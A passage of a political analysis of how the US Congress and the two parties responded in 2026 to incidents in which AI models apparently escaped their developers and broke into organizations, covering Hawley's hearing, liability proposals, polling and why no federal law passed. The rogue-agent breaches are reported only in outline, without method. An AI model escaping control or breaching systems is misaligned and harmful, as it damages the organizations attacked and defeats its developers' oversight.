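Republican senators took different positions at Senator Josh Hawley's September 30 hearing on rogue AI agents. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. Hawley said that AI agents were products and that companies should pay for the harm they cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party.

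Hawley did not endorse the warnings that Trump had dismissed. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and complained about executives who talk about the end of the world but refuse to take the blame. Other Republicans may find this position easier to adopt because it treats the incidents as misconduct by Big Tech and requires no view on catastrophic risk.

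The Democrats at the hearing wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews. Andy Kim of New Jersey said voluntary commitments were not enough. Blumenthal promoted another bill, sponsored with Hawley, that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of control. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

Democrats at the hearing drew roughly the same lesson from the incidents, while Republicans drew several different ones. If AI had already divided the parties the way gun control has, Republicans would have been more united against new rules.

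The positions moved further apart after the election. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said on November 4 that her party's first priority in the new Congress should be a pause in advanced AI development, new regulation and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who sponsors such a ban, agreed the next day. On November 6 Trump wrote that "only foolish leadership" would turn down the wealth that AI could bring to states. But Ansari and Casar do not speak for every Democrat, and AP found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

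Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, instead told MeriTalk that Congress should work across party lines to strengthen the country's cyber defenses, and that defenders must be able to use advanced AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* predicted a similar response, buying more AI for defense. Both parties could support such a program, and it would make future attacks less harmful, but it would place no new duties on the developers whose models had escaped.

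### Public opinion before and after

A pollster could tell whether the incidents pushed voters apart only by asking the same question in the same way before and after July 21. The polls on how fast AI is developing don't allow that comparison, because Pew asked in February, YouGov around the start of June and AP-NORC in September, each with its own sample. Annenberg interviewed many of the same people twice, but its second round ran in June and July, so at least some answers came before OpenAI's disclosure.

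AP-NORC found a much wider party gap than YouGov had, but the pollsters used different methods, so the increase isn't good evidence that the incidents divided voters. They may still have done so, because opposite shifts in the two parties could cancel out in the national average, which barely changed.

Even with a perfect before-and-after poll, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the incidents, because voters also heard Amodei's warning, Trump's posts and a midterm campaign. A survey in mid-August would have helped, because by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed breaches but Trump had not yet written his September posts. If Republicans had become less worried between August and late September, his posts would be a more likely cause than the breaches.

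Chance alone could also change the party gap by up to about 10 points between two separate polls as large as Annenberg's. Annenberg could measure any change more precisely by reinterviewing the people it polled in the spring and summer. Those who answered in June would be the most useful, because they could not yet have heard about the attack.

### Why there is still no federal law

Party division may be one reason Congress passed no AI safety bill, but none reached a final vote that could have shown a split, and most of the main bills had sponsors from both parties. Division can still stop a bill before a vote, because the majority's leaders decide what reaches the floor and rarely choose a bill that most of their own members oppose. Republican leaders may have held back AI bills for that reason, or because Trump opposed AI safety rules.

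Trump's own view is a more direct explanation. He opposed binding rules both before and after the attack on Hugging Face, and Speaker Mike Johnson publicly agreed with him. Johnson also joined Trump's meeting with the AI executives on September 29, the day the White House announced the accord. This suggests that Republican leaders can accept outside audits if Trump approves of them and no law requires them. But Trump never had to veto anything, so nobody knows whether he would have blocked a narrow bill that Republican senators wanted.

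The election calendar clearly played a part. Congress had 15 weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the election, and was in recess for part of them. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone by mid-September. But Congress can act quickly in an election year, as it did after the Uvalde shooting in 2022. The calendar also explains less with each month after the election. Lieu argued in November that Congress could pass his kill switch bill before the new members took office, but Democrats who want stronger rules have a reason to wait until January, when their party will control both chambers.

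Congress is also poorly organized to deal with AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Senators had not agreed whether to create a new committee. Disputes like these can delay a bill that both parties support.

The industry's influence is harder to measure. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the weeks before Hawley's hearing, which shows that it had access to lawmakers but not whether it changed their minds. The spokesperson said OpenAI wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Hawley accused AI companies of seeking an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing their own rules. The companies therefore did not oppose all regulation, but they may have steered Congress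 away from rules that would cost them money, such as liability for developers. Dickinson Wright describes new contract terms from one major AI provider that make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. That provider would stand to lose if Congress made developers pay for them.

The size of the harm also matters. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed a model had broken in. A stolen password or a copied database is hard to picture, and no grieving families came to Washington. Hawley had to imagine an AI agent shutting down a hospital emergency room or a bank to explain why the issue mattered. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) released a letter urging the government not to wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal testing standards, which implies the Meta breach had not been consequential enough to force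 action.

These breaches also appear to fall well short of the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic, so Congress's failure to respond to them is weak evidence of how it would respond to a catastrophe. But the House vote after the 1991 Killeen shooting showed that serious harm doesn't guarantee action.

Trump's opposition and the incidents' limited harm probably explain more of Congress's inaction than party division does. Trump's opposition gave Republican members a reason not to act, and because the harm was limited, they faced little public pressure to act anyway. The calendar also made it easy for both parties to delay. A new president, a worse incident or a few more months would each remove one of these obstacles, so the lack of a law in December 2026 is weak evidence of a lasting deadlock.

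### What a deadly incident would test

A deadly incident after January would probably force Republicans to vote on AI safety, which none of the 2026 incidents did. Democratic leaders will control what reaches the floor and could bring up a bill within weeks. The number of Republicans who voted for it would be much better evidence of where the party stands than statements or sponsorship. If almost all of them voted against a narrow bill, AI safety would look much more like gun control. A party-line vote on a bill that also banned superintelligence or paused all advanced development would be less informative, because some Republicans might reject those parts and still favor audits.

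Trump would have to decide whether to sign a bill. He wrote in a post that the country needs no guardrail except a strong president, so he could not easily say that someone else should have prevented the deaths. In the same post, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He might punish one company instead of accepting rules for all of them, because a prosecution would let him look tough without admitting that regulation was too weak.

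Such a prosecution could be difficult. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind. A developer might be careless without intending anyone to die. He thought existing consumer protection and tort law could still hold companies responsible, and he recommended strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm without proof of carelessness. If prosecutors had to drop a case because nobody intended the harm, members of both parties might want to close the gap. Congress could then pass a liability law but still let developers release models without an audit.

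Democrats and Republicans might also disagree about what caused a fatal incident. Few people disputed the causes of the 2026 incidents, because the companies admitted their models were responsible. A developer facing lawsuits over a death would have more reason to stay silent or blame the customer using its model. If the vaccine experiment is a guide, voters would mainly believe an explanation from their own party's leaders. The bipartisan House AI safety caucus plans to investigate the causes of incidents through its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies.

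Phil Aroneanu, who directs the campaign group Irreplaceable, told AP that even people who want AI development to go ahead without limits know their position is untenable, and that once political resistance to limits breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". He campaigns for a halt to frontier AI, so he has a reason to sound confident. A deadly incident would test his prediction, but the political response would depend on the type of incident. If China used AI to attack an American hospital, many Republicans would see a reason to build stronger AI faster. If an American company's model caused the same deaths by accident, it would be harder for them to blame a foreign rival.
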